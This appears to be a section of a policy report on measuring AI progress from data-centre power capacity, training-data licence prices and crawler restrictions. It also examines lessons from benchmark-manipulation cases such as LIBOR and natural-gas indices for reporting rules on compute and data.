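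When Epoch AI does not know which chips a data centre uses, it infers them from the owner and the date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This inference is reasonable for an ordinary commercial data centre but would be wrong if a company deliberately installed unexpected chips.

Power capacity also doesn't show who uses a site. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and the cooling equipment looks the same however they divide the site. Epoch AI says such arrangements are often secret. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that a data centre can run many workloads at once, so a government should not treat a 946 MW site as evidence of a 946 MW training run.

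Actual electricity use would reveal a little more, since AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. A site that used only 10% might have missing or idle chips. But a monthly total would not show whether a company was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Power stations that bypass the grid

A data centre that produces its own electricity may not appear in a grid operator's records. To get power quickly for Colossus 2, xAI installed natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. The Texas audit may miss sites that generate all their own power and sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting without ERCOT's approval, so the audit, which was meant to improve the data, could cause some projects to be left out of it.

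On-site power stations are still difficult to hide. Gas turbines need air-quality permits, and the applications often include the owner, the address and the number of planned buildings. Turbines are also visible from above. Epoch AI calculated from the power equipment at Colossus 2 that the site could support about 900 MW of IT power, close to its estimate based on cooling. A government that relied on grid records would also need to check environmental permits to cover such sites.

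### Official surveys

Regulators can also ask data centres directly about their resource use. Texas already had a mandatory survey of water and power use, but Abbott said some data centres had failed to comply. The audit that followed had a stronger penalty, since projects that did not co-operate could lose their chance of a grid connection. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions and received responses from 95% of projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

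Few of the answers will be public. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and locations. By 3 December, the developers of only six projects had said they were willing. ERCOT then offered to publish the county instead of exact coordinates, which may persuade a few more. It will release a combined report, but outsiders won't be able to compare most individual answers with satellite images.

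The survey would be more useful for tracking AI if it also asked about chips, as Malaysia plans to do. The disclosures that National Law Review lists cover ownership, tax breaks, cooling and projected power use, but not the type of chip or the companies that will use it.

Texas may soon collect energy data more regularly. In November, staff at the state's utility commission proposed a standard contract for large customers that would require them to disclose their energy use and allow ERCOT to audit it. The contract would apply only to sites that connect to the grid, so a data centre running entirely on its own turbines would not have to sign it.

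## Prices and access terms for training data

Electricity records and satellite images can help an outsider estimate how much hardware a developer runs, but not what the developer trains its models on. Developers collect much of their training data (the text, images and other material from which a model learns) free from public websites. They also buy licences, pay specialists to write new material and generate data with their own models. Some of the prices are public, as are the rules many websites set for AI companies. But these prices depend heavily on bargaining and copyright law, so they are a weaker guide to AI progress than chip prices.

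### Why training data has no price index

A price index needs a standard unit. Hours on an H100 are similar enough that CF Benchmarks can average the prices of 15 providers. Training data has no such unit, because a million words of forum posts can't replace a million words of surgical textbooks, and another copy of a text is worth almost nothing to a developer that already has it.

Owners can also sell the same data repeatedly. Reddit licenses its users' public forum discussions to both Google and OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*. Unlike renting out a GPU, licensing these discussions to one company doesn't reduce what Reddit can sell to others, so the price is weak evidence of scarcity.

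Suppose a developer expects an archive to add $50 million to its profits, but could get $35 million of that benefit from free material. It will pay at most $15 million for a licence. If the owner expects to lose $2 million in other business by selling the licence, any price between $2 million and $15 million leaves both sides better off. If a court then bans the use of the free material, the developer's maximum rises to $50 million, even though demand for AI has not changed.

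Most large deals also combine several rights. Khan, in *RDDT Stock Sinks on Reports of Reddit-Alphabet AI Feud*, describes Google's agreement with Reddit as covering real-time access to train Google's Gemini models and improve its search results. Other agreements let a developer display extracts or require it to link to the source. When a single annual fee covers all these terms, there is no separate price for training.

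The fee may include compensation for lost visitors. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit was considering whether to restrict Google's access or demand much more money, because Google's AI answers gave people less reason to visit Reddit. IBTimes UK reported that Reuters, Politico and The Economist were also reconsidering their relationships with Google. If Reddit gets a higher fee, the increase could reflect lost advertising revenue rather than its posts becoming more valuable for training.

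### What company accounts show

Audited accounts provide the most reliable figures, but they cover whole lines of business. Reddit includes data licensing in "other revenue", along with smaller products such as subscriptions. Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026) lists this line at $15.2 million in 2023, $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025. If the smaller products still earned what the whole line earned in 2023, licensing brought in about $125 million in 2025.

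Growth then accelerated. Other revenue was $39 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 15% from a year earlier, according to Barchart's *Reddit Could Limit Google’s Access to Its Content* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports $43 million for the second quarter, up 24%, and $48 million for the third, up 35%. The increase could have come from higher prices, new customers or more access sold to existing ones, and the total does not show which.

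Reddit also discloses how much revenue it still expects from long-term contracts, which are mainly content licences. At the end of 2025, it expected $118.9 million in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. This 79% drop probably reflects current contracts ending around then, rather than a forecast of lower demand for data. Google's contract was approaching its expiry date in July.

Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs and video, has a similar line called "Data, Distribution, and Services". It reported revenue from this line of $137.3 million in 2023, $175.3 million in 2024 and $203.3 million in 2025. The line includes descriptions of images (metadata) for training AI, but also custom filming by the company's studios. Shutterstock (2026) attributed the growth in 2025 primarily to metadata sales.

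Revenue from the line then fell year over year, by 16% to $56.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Shutterstock (2026)) and by 76% to $15.8 million in the third. Shutterstock (2026) said that delivery timing affects when it records data revenue, and its chief executive, Jon Oringer, blamed "deal timing volatility". The company had explained weak first-quarter revenue similarly (Shutterstock (2026)).

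Timing could explain much of the fall, since a few large deliveries can dominate a quarter, but customers might also be buying less. Contracted future revenue does little to show which explanation is right. At the end of 2025, Shutterstock had about $35.3 million of undelivered work under contract, mainly for data, to be completed over five years. That is only 17% of the line's 2025 revenue, so the company depends on signing new deals, and a quarter with few new deals looks the same as a lasting drop in demand.

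Some of Shutterstock's data customers also have a right to cancel, so the announced value of a data contract can exceed what the customer eventually pays. At the end of 2024, the company held $13.0 million in reserve for possible refunds. During 2025 it converted $5.0 million of refund reserves into revenue, and by the end of the year it had no reserve left.

Accounts occasionally contain enough detail to estimate the size of a deal. Getty Images (2026), another photo agency, signed two large agreements in the last quarter of 2025. One gave a customer the right to display existing pictures, and the other covered the use of Getty's data and creative content. Getty recorded much of the revenue early and spread it across three business lines. It also disclosed that subscriptions made up 48.6% of its $282.3 million revenue, and would have made up 56.6% without the two deals. Subscriptions brought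 in about $137 million, so revenue without the deals would have been about $242 million. The deals therefore added about $40 million that quarter. The data deal cannot be estimated separately from Getty's figures.

Because there are so few customers, signing a contract a few weeks early can change these quarterly figures much more than Nvidia's, so annual totals are safer to use.

### Why the Anthropic settlement is not a market price

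The most precise public figure comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading their books from pirate libraries. On 20 July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion settlement. According to its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 works, which gives about $3,100 per work before costs. Press reports usually round this to $3,000.

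Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended a claim about its past behaviour, so it is not a market price, which a buyer pays for future use. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use, meaning that US copyright law allowed it without permission. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* explains that the violation was keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that Anthropic would not necessarily use for training.

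Anthropic did not get a licence either. The authors gave up claims about past copying and training, but kept any claims about what Claude writes and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025. A company that wanted to use the books legally would still have to buy copies or negotiate.

The legal penalties for infringement also influenced the amount. US law sets damages per infringed work, normally from $750 up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The settlement is about four times that minimum. At trial, Anthropic risked hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, and the authors risked getting nothing. A different legal minimum would probably have changed the settlement, even if the books had been equally useful to Anthropic.

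The payment for each book depends on how many owners file claims, which has no bearing on the book's value as training data. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, after fees and expenses, goes to claimants, so fewer claims mean larger payments. After $101.6 million for lawyers and about $15 million for administration, roughly $1.38 billion remains. Owners had claimed 440,490 works by April, which comes to about $3,140 per work. If they had claimed only half the works on the list, the payment would have been about $5,700 per work.

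The result depends even more on how many books are counted. The settlement covers only works with an ISBN or ASIN (Amazon's product identifier) that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Dividing $1.5 billion by all 7 million pirated copies gives only about $210 per copy.

The $3,000 could be higher or lower than a fair licence fee, because the threat of damages pushed the amount up while the fair-use ruling and the authors' risk of losing pushed it down. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and some are suing separately. Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that some of them hope to recover significantly more on their own.

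### Offers to authors and press reports

Prices in voluntary book licences are closer to market prices. In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors of some older non-fiction titles $2,500 each to let an AI company train on their books for three years. The AI company would pay $5,000 per title, and HarperCollins would keep the other half. The terms became public because an author posted the offer, and the publisher confirmed that it had a deal. The main weakness of this evidence is that it is a uniform price from one publisher, which bestselling authors may have refused and authors whose books had stopped selling may have welcomed.

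Most reported prices for news and forum licences come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Is Said to Sign AI Content Licensing Deal Ahead of IPO* (2024) reported that Reddit had told prospective investors about a deal worth about $60 million a year. Reuters then named Google as the customer. The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's products. The Journal valued Amazon's 2025 agreement with the New York Times at $20–25 million a year.

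Leaks like these are easy to distort. Reddit was about to sell shares when the $60 million figure appeared, and it was negotiating a renewal when the press reported its complaints about Google in July 2026. A seller benefits if other buyers believe someone has already paid a high price. Credits also make a deal look larger, because providing them may cost OpenAI much less than their face value.

Company filings can be used to check leaked prices. Before its share sale, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*. The leaked figure of $60 million a year for Google's contract is plausible, since it would account for $120–180 million of that total.

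The table ranks the evidence by how reliable each figure is.

| Evidence | Figure | Why the figure is reliable or not | Main obstacle to using it as a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | Reddit $140.0 million and Shutterstock $203.3 million (2025) | Auditors check it | Combines many contracts and products |
| Court order | $1.5 billion for 482,460 books (July 2026) | A judge approved it and the order is public | Compensation for past conduct |
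| Offer to authors | $5,000 per book for three years (November 2024) | An author published the terms | One publisher and one buyer |
| Press reports | Reddit about $60 million, New York Times $20–25 million a year (2024–2025) | Relies on unnamed people | Combines training with other rights |

The offer to authors ranks only third for reliability, but it comes closest to a price for training. A government that wants to know what data costs would learn more from a few hundred such contracts than from perfectly audited totals.

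### Converting book prices into dollars per million tokens

Developers measure text in tokens, so a price per token makes it possible to compare books with other data. The conversion depends on the length of a book. A common rule of thumb is four tokens for every three English words, so a book of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens. The calculation is:

price per million tokens = price per book × 1,000,000 ÷ tokens per book

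For the settlement, this gives $3,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 133,333 = $22,500. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths. The last row uses an assumed cost of $15 for a developer to buy and scan a printed book.

| Way of getting the book | Cost per book | 60,000 words | 100,000 words | 150,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | $37,500 | $22,500 | $15,000 |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 | $62,500 | $37,500 | $25,000 |
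| Buying and scanning a copy | $15 (assumed) | $188 | $113 | $75 |

The voluntary licence costs two-thirds more per book than the settlement, although it lasts only three years. HarperCollins selected the titles for the licence, while the court case included hundreds of thousands of books that no AI company had chosen individually, so the higher price does not show that the settlement was too small.

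Scanning is more than 300 times cheaper than the licence. Anthropic scanned millions of printed books after removing their bindings, and Alsup ruled that this conversion was also fair use. If other courts agree, a developer would have little reason to pay $5,000 for text it can buy in a shop. It might still pay to get a clean digital file, obtain hard-to-find books or avoid a lawsuit. If higher courts reject the ruling, licence prices could rise sharply without any change in AI technology.

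Developers cannot be paying such prices for most of their data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At $22,500 per million tokens, that would cost about $338 billion, more than twice Amazon's total capital spending in 2025. Book prices therefore apply to a small, selected part of the training data, and the average token costs far less.

### How many websites restrict AI crawlers

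Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites and copy what they find. A website's owner can post a public text file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should avoid. For example, an owner can ask OpenAI's GPTBot to stay out while still allowing the crawler that Google uses for search. The file does not block access, so a crawler can ignore it.

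The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, measured these restrictions in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). They examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three widely used datasets (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). They used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to track changes from 2016 to April 2024.

Restrictions rose rapidly in the last year of that period, after OpenAI and Google published ways to opt out. By the end, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4, but at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A government could describe the same dataset as almost entirely open or nearly half closed, depending on which measure it used. The 5% figure is more useful to a developer that wants as much text as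 possible, and the 28% figure to one that wants current text from major sites.

The audit is now more than two years old, and later measurements cover narrower groups. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025 and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that collects training data. Comparing this figure with the audit's would not show a trend, because BuzzStream measured a share of websites and the audit measured shares of tokens.

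Counting robots.txt files also misses stronger restrictions, such as login requirements. In October 2026, Reddit announced that it would require people to log in to see most of its content. *Reddit-Aktie bricht ein* (2026) reports that tests would begin that quarter in selected markets outside the US, and that protecting Reddit's data was one of the reasons. Reddit also wants more information for targeting advertisements, so even this change is not purely a response to AI.

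A developer that saved a copy of C4, a dataset built from web pages collected in 2019, can still train on those pages after their owners restrict access. New restrictions are therefore better evidence about access to new text than about the total amount available to established developers. They would be more of an obstacle for a new company without an archive.

### Which access terms outsiders can check

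Anyone can download a robots.txt file and compare it with older copies, but it is much harder to tell whether crawlers obey it. The site's owner has records of visits, but a crawler can be disguised as an ordinary browser. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI crawler requests made in violation of robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures cover only its own customers and the crawlers it recognises.

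A test can sometimes reveal that crawlers are ignoring websites' restrictions, without access to the developer's records. In August 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had created new websites that no search engine listed, barred all crawlers from them, then asked Perplexity about their content and received detailed answers. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Regulators could run the same test at little cost, though it works better for search products than for training, because months may pass before a text affects a model's answers.

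Cloudflare can also enforce restrictions, because requests pass through its network before they reach the website. In July 2025, it began testing a system that charges crawlers for each page:

1. The website's owner sets a price per request.
2. A crawler asks for a page. If it has not agreed to pay, Cloudflare sends back the price and the web's standard code for "payment required".
3. The crawler asks again and accepts the price. It can also state a maximum price in its first request.
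4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the owner.

At one cent for a page of 1,000 tokens, a developer would pay $10 per million tokens, compared with $37,500 per million under the HarperCollins licence. The page price covers a single visit, so the developer would pay again to collect an updated version. Unlike a licence, the payment might not settle what the developer may do with the text afterwards.

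The Really Simple Licensing (RSL) standard lets website owners state the terms for using their content in a form that software can read. It launched in September 2025 with backing from Reddit, Yahoo and other web companies. A site's robots.txt file points crawlers to a second file that contains the terms. Owners can offer content free, require attribution or a subscription, or charge for each page collected. They can also charge each time a model uses the content to answer a question. RSL does not block crawlers, so owners who want to enforce their terms need a blocking service such as Cloudflare's or legal help.

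| System | What an outsider can check | What only the companies involved can see |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | The instructions and their history | Which crawlers obeyed |
| Cloudflare's charges | The price, if the outsider runs a crawler that Cloudflare recognises | How many pages crawlers paid for |
| RSL | The published terms, including any price | Whether anyone accepted them and how often a model used the content |

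An RSL price is a posted price, with the same weaknesses as an advertised GPU rate. Cloudflare could produce more useful data because it processes the payments. It could publish the median price of completed crawls and the number of pages, much as Ornn does with GPU rentals. Such an index would still leave out whole archives that developers license privately.

### What developers pay for new data

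Developers increasingly pay people to write difficult questions, correct a model's answers or grade them against a list of criteria. These costs are easier to interpret than licence fees, because a specialist can't spend the same hour on two projects.

Pay for data work varies widely by task. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while their employer, Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour. The workers received at most 16% of that rate, so wages alone can be a poor measure of what data costs developers.

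By 2025, much of the demand was for professionals. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, said in October that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million covers about 17,600 hours of work, or 2,200 people working eight hours each. The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models that its AI could learn from.

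New expert writing costs more per token than licensed books. A specialist who earns $85 an hour and writes 500 words an hour, or about 667 tokens, costs roughly $127,000 per million tokens before the recruiter's fee. But developers buy far fewer of these tokens, and a single grading scheme can help train a model on thousands of its own attempts at a task.

Job advertisements can show which skills developers want a model to have before that model appears. A sudden rise in advertisements for chemists who can grade laboratory instructions would give a government a reason to ask what the work was for. Advertisements often include the pay, required qualifications and expected hours, but they usually leave out the developer's name because recruiters such as Mercor act as intermediaries.

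The content of job advertisements is more informative than their number. A recruiter can post the same vacancy in 20 cities, keep it open to build a list of candidates, or advertise $150 an hour and offer most applicants less. It could also distort the count deliberately at almost no cost. A researcher could remove duplicates and ask workers what they were paid and how many hours they received. Tax records of payments to contractors would be better evidence, but only a government could use them.

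Higher pay has at least two explanations. Developers may be competing for the same specialists, or their models may now be able to do the easier tasks, leaving work that only more expensive people can do. In the second case, the average rate rises even if a doctor and a student each earn the same as before. An index would need to track pay for a fixed type of work, such as an hour of grading by a qualified doctor.

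### How synthetic data weakens the link with AI progress

Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, can be very cheap. Silicon Data's token index showed a price of $0.65 per million tokens in November 2026. At that price, a developer that kept only one in every 100 generated texts would pay $65 per million usable tokens, before the cost of checking them. The HarperCollins licence costs almost 600 times as much per token.

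Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft reported that it made up about 40% of the training mix for its Phi-4 model, released in December 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learnt to reason through trial and error, without human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems with answers that software could check. When answers can be checked this way, the developer mainly needs good problems and plenty of compute.

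Synthetic data has limits as a substitute for human text. Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models got worse over several generations when each was trained on the previous one's output. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding synthetic data to the original human data, instead of replacing it, avoided this collapse. Human text therefore remains valuable, but a developer can reuse the same collection for many generations of models without buying more.

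As a result, a fall in licence prices could accompany either slower or faster AI progress. Developers might be buying less because their businesses are struggling, or because synthetic data works well. Shutterstock's fall of 76% fits both explanations, as well as the company's own. The amount of compute that developers use to generate and check data would help distinguish these explanations, but they rarely publish it.

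### What the EU and California require developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. A developer has to cover:

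- the types of data and their approximate size
- the main public datasets
- whether it has commercial licences, and for which types of content
- the crawlers it used, when they collected data and the largest websites they visited
- whether it used data from its customers or synthetic data

Under the template, developers list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected, though small companies can list fewer. Owners of major sites can then check whether a developer collected their pages, but the summary doesn't list individual works.

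The template does not require developers to state what they paid for licences or whom they paid. Even if a licence price became public elsewhere, the summary would rarely give the token count needed to calculate a unit price, because developers report the size of their text data in broad bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a $100 million data budget within it could mean anything from $10 to $100,000 per million tokens.

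California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a high-level description of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, the period of collection and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the datasets but, as in the EU, they do not have to give the price.

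These disclosures could still help a government interpret prices it finds elsewhere. For instance, if several developers reported that they had started licensing video, an increase in a video agency's data revenue would be more likely to come from AI developers. But the disclosures depend on developers' own statements, and outsiders have few ways to notice an omitted dataset.

### Trade secrets and the case for disclosure

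Developers argue that the choice of training data is one of their main advantages over competitors. xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, claiming that the law would violate its right to free speech and force it to reveal trade secrets. The trade secret argument is strongest for details such as how a developer filters its data or how much weight it gives each source, because a competitor could copy those choices without paying for the experiments behind them. The argument is weaker for the names of large public websites, which every major developer already knows.

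Rights holders reply that they cannot object to uses they don't know about, and the Anthropic case supports them. Owners could claim payment for 482,460 named works only after a lawsuit in which, according to the court, both sides carried out extensive discovery, the process that makes opponents share internal records. Few individual authors could afford such a case, and a list of the pirate libraries Anthropic used would have alerted them much earlier. Because disclosure could alert rights holders, developers may resist it to avoid lawsuits as well as to protect their methods.

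Disclosing that a developer paid $5,000 per book would help authors negotiate, but it would not help competitors train better models. A developer that had paid one publisher a high price might then face the same demand from every other publisher, which would hurt it commercially but hardly expose a technical secret. Small publishers would gain most, because they sign few contracts and have little idea what others receive.

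Publishing every contract could also help a few large publishers keep their prices in line with one another, as the memory makers did by exchanging information privately. Publishing delayed average prices, calculated from enough contracts to hide individual deals, would reduce that risk and still give authors a guide to the market. To calculate these averages, a regulator would need the contracts, which neither the EU's template nor AB 2013 requires developers to hand over.

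## Reporting rules: LIBOR, natural gas, livestock, and what compute and data would need

Most of the GPU rents and data licence fees that a government would want to see are in private contracts. Regulators have dealt with similar problems in the markets for bank loans, natural gas and livestock, where published prices depended on what companies chose to report. A government could adapt those regulators' rules to compute and training data, but would need to avoid their mistakes.

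### How one false answer could move LIBOR

LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate) was a set of interest rates for unsecured loans between banks, calculated from banks' own statements rather than from actual loans. Each morning, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could have borrowed a reasonable amount just before 11 a.m. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012), which settled charges against Barclays, explains that Thomson Reuters discarded the highest and lowest quarters of these rates and averaged the remaining eight.

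That implies a panel of 16 banks. Suppose their honest answers run from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The table shows what happens if one or two of the banks with lower answers submit 3.30% instead.

| Submissions | Answers left after trimming | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 3.04% to 3.11% | 3.075% |
| The 3.02% bank submits 3.30% | 3.05% to 3.12% | 3.085% |
| The 3.02% and 3.03% banks submit 3.30% | 3.06% to 3.13% | 3.095% |

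Thomson Reuters would discard any false submission of 3.30%, but the submission would still change the average. It would take one of the four discarded places at the top, so an honest submission of 3.12% would move into the average and one of 3.04% would drop out at the bottom. A false submission of 30% would have the same effect, so discarding the extremes limits how far one bank can distort the average but does not prevent it. On a $10 billion interest-rate swap (a contract to exchange interest payments), 0.01 percentage points over three months is worth $250,000.

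According to CFTC (2012), about $350 trillion of swaps and $10 trillion of loans depended on LIBOR. From 2005 to 2007, and occasionally until 2009, traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rates to submit ones that would make their trades more profitable, and the submitters often agreed. Barclays had no specific internal controls on submissions. Some of its traders also worked with other banks to influence Euribor, a similar rate for the euro.

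Barclays had another reason to lie during the financial crisis. Every bank's submitted rate was public, and a high rate suggested that other banks considered that bank risky. Senior managers therefore told the submitters to lower their rates. The CFTC found no evidence that these managers wanted to move LIBOR itself. A cloud company could similarly overstate its rents to reassure lenders, even if it had no position in compute futures.

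Barclays paid $200 million to the CFTC, $160 million under an agreement with the US Department of Justice, and £59.5 million to the UK's financial regulator. By May 2015, its CFTC penalties had reached $715 million across three benchmark cases, including one on foreign exchange rates (CFTC 2015). Fines across all banks for manipulating LIBOR and related rates totaled roughly $9 billion.

The CFTC also ordered Barclays to give its own transactions the most weight when it chose a rate, and to keep traders away from submitters. Regulators later replaced LIBOR. Banks stopped submitting dollar LIBOR rates in June 2023, and most dollar contracts moved to SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans secured by US government debt.

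SOFR is hard to manipulate because the loans behind it usually exceed $1 trillion a day. No part of the GPU rental market has nearly as many transactions. SOFR also measures something different from LIBOR, since rates on secured loans depend little on how risky a bank is. An index of completed GPU rentals could likewise be more reliable than a survey but miss the long contracts that matter most to AI developers.

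### False trades in natural gas

US natural gas indices were already based on transactions, but publishers depended on companies to report them honestly. Each index is a volume-weighted average of the prices in fixed-price deals that buyers and sellers voluntarily report to a publisher such as Platts. According to FERC (2022), the federal energy regulator, companies misreported deals to manipulate prices in the western US during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

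Some companies reported trades that never happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Dynegy to Settle Futures Probe for $5 Million* describes false prices and volumes that the energy company Dynegy sent to index publishers between January 2000 and June 2002. Traders at Coral Energy regularly received emailed instructions on how to report prices to benefit their positions. CFTC (2007) announced that five of them had settled charges for $1 million.

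Other penalties were larger. The CFTC's *Enforcement Actions* page lists $81 million that the federal government collected from American Electric Power, including $30 million for the CFTC. Subsidiaries of Aquila and Xcel paid the CFTC $26.5 million and $16 million. The CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Continues its Aggressive Enforcement Program* (2007) reports a total of $308 million since December 2002, from cases against 38 companies and 25 individuals. That total also covers other offences, such as wash trades, in which a trader in effect buys from itself.

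FERC's *Commission Issues Guidelines on Price Indices* (2003) announced standards meant to restore confidence in the indices:

| | Companies that report deals | Index publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Publish a code of conduct | Publish their methods and keep individual data confidential |
| Data | Report every deal with an unaffiliated company, with its price, volume, location and delivery period | Publish the total volume, number of deals, and highest, lowest and average price |
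| Checks | Use staff independent of trading, and help to correct errors | Match purchases with sales and correct serious errors |
| Records | Keep data on reported deals and review them | Publish the result of a yearly independent audit and give FERC access for investigations |

Reporting remained voluntary. FERC gave companies that followed the standards a "safe harbour", under which it would presume they had reported accurately and in good faith unless someone showed otherwise.

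Reporting increased at first, but FERC estimates that the volume reported fell by about 58% between 2010 and 2020. Cornerstone Research's *Characteristics of U.S. Natural Gas Transactions* (2025) puts reporting companies' share of eligible fixed-price volume at 62% in 2008 and 29% in 2024. Of the 668 companies and groups that filed an annual form with FERC for 2024, 83 reported deals to an index publisher.

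Companies can use an index without contributing to it, and those that contribute take on work and legal risk. Analysts have suggested that companies found the reporting systems too expensive and didn't trust the safe harbour to protect them if they made honest mistakes. In 2022, FERC tried to make reporting easier by letting companies report only next-day deals or only next-month deals, and by requiring self-audits only every two years. The share was 29% in both 2023 and 2024, with no sign of a recovery.

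Meanwhile, more gas came to depend on the indices. For every unit of gas whose price may have entered an index directly, contracts used index prices for 3.6 units in 2008 and 21.3 in 2024. A false report of a given size could therefore affect about six times as much gas as in 2008. Platts has reduced this risk since 2017 by adding anonymous deals from ICE's trading platform. Greg Leonard of Cornerstone Research interprets the growth in index pricing as a sign that companies with money at stake trust the indices. That may be right for the busiest locations, but a company may also use an index it doubts because it has no practical alternative.

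### Mandatory reporting in livestock

The US livestock market had a problem that also exists in compute: a few large buyers increasingly used private contracts. Meat packers, the companies that slaughter animals and sell the meat, used to report prices voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act* explains that the industry became more concentrated in the 1990s and packers bought fewer animals in open negotiation. Voluntary reports did not cover the private arrangements that replaced those purchases.

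Congress made livestock reporting mandatory in a 1999 law, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) introduced the system in April 2001. The rules cover plants that slaughtered an average of at least 125,000 cattle or 100,000 pigs a year over the previous five years. For a new plant, USDA uses an estimate of capacity, so a lack of slaughter history does not exempt it. Packers have to report forward contracts and formula purchases (whose price depends on another price) as well as negotiated purchases.

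With so few packers, an average could reveal what one company paid. The USDA's *Confidentiality Guidelines for the Livestock Mandatory Reporting Program* therefore set three conditions for publishing a figure, all measured over the previous 60 days:

- At least three companies provided data at least half the time.
- No company provided more than 70% of the data.
- No company was the only one reporting more than 20% of the time.

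This "3/70/20" test gives incomplete protection because it allows USDA to publish on a day when only one packer reported, and the average is then that packer's own price. Readers would not know which packer it was, though a competitor might guess. USDA adopted the test in August 2001 because a stricter version had blocked too many reports. USDA also publishes rolling averages, and combines regions when local figures would reveal too much.

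Mandatory reporting can still produce wrong data. The Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Price Reporting* (2001) records that an error in USDA's software produced incorrect prices within weeks of the program's launch. People could also file false reports, as a case about a different USDA price report suggests. The CFTC alleged that a trader and two feedlot managers reported fake sales of young cattle in October 2003, raising the settlement price of a futures contract by $2.85.

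### What the IOSCO principles demand

Compute Desk describes its GPU indices as "IOSCO-compliant". IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) contains 19 principles for companies that publish reference prices. IOSCO issued a separate set in 2012 for oil price reporting agencies, such as Platts, which often have to estimate a price from a few deals.

| | Financial benchmarks | Oil price reporting agencies |
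|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Use real transactions between independent parties where possible, and rank other types of data | Give priority to completed deals, then bids and offers, and encourage companies to submit all their data |
| Methods | Publish the method, explain how each value was reached and consult on important changes | Publish the method, state the minimum data required (or why there is no minimum) and explain any use of judgement |
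| Conflicts | Identify conflicts of interest and protect the calculation from them | Keep the publisher's commercial interests, and those of its staff, from influencing prices |
| Audit | Arrange independent internal or external audits and keep records for five years | Arrange a yearly external audit and keep records for five years |

Neither set of principles specifies how many transactions or companies an index needs. A publisher can follow the principles and still use quotes or its own judgement when there are no deals, as long as it discloses this. Anyone relying on a claim of compliance should therefore ask for the audit report and the share of recent values that came from actual rentals.

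### Whether benchmark law covers compute indices

IOSCO's principles are voluntary, but EU law makes similar requirements compulsory for some indices. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 removed most smaller indices from the law. According to the law firm CMS, it still covers critical and significant benchmarks, two types of climate benchmark and certain commodity benchmarks.

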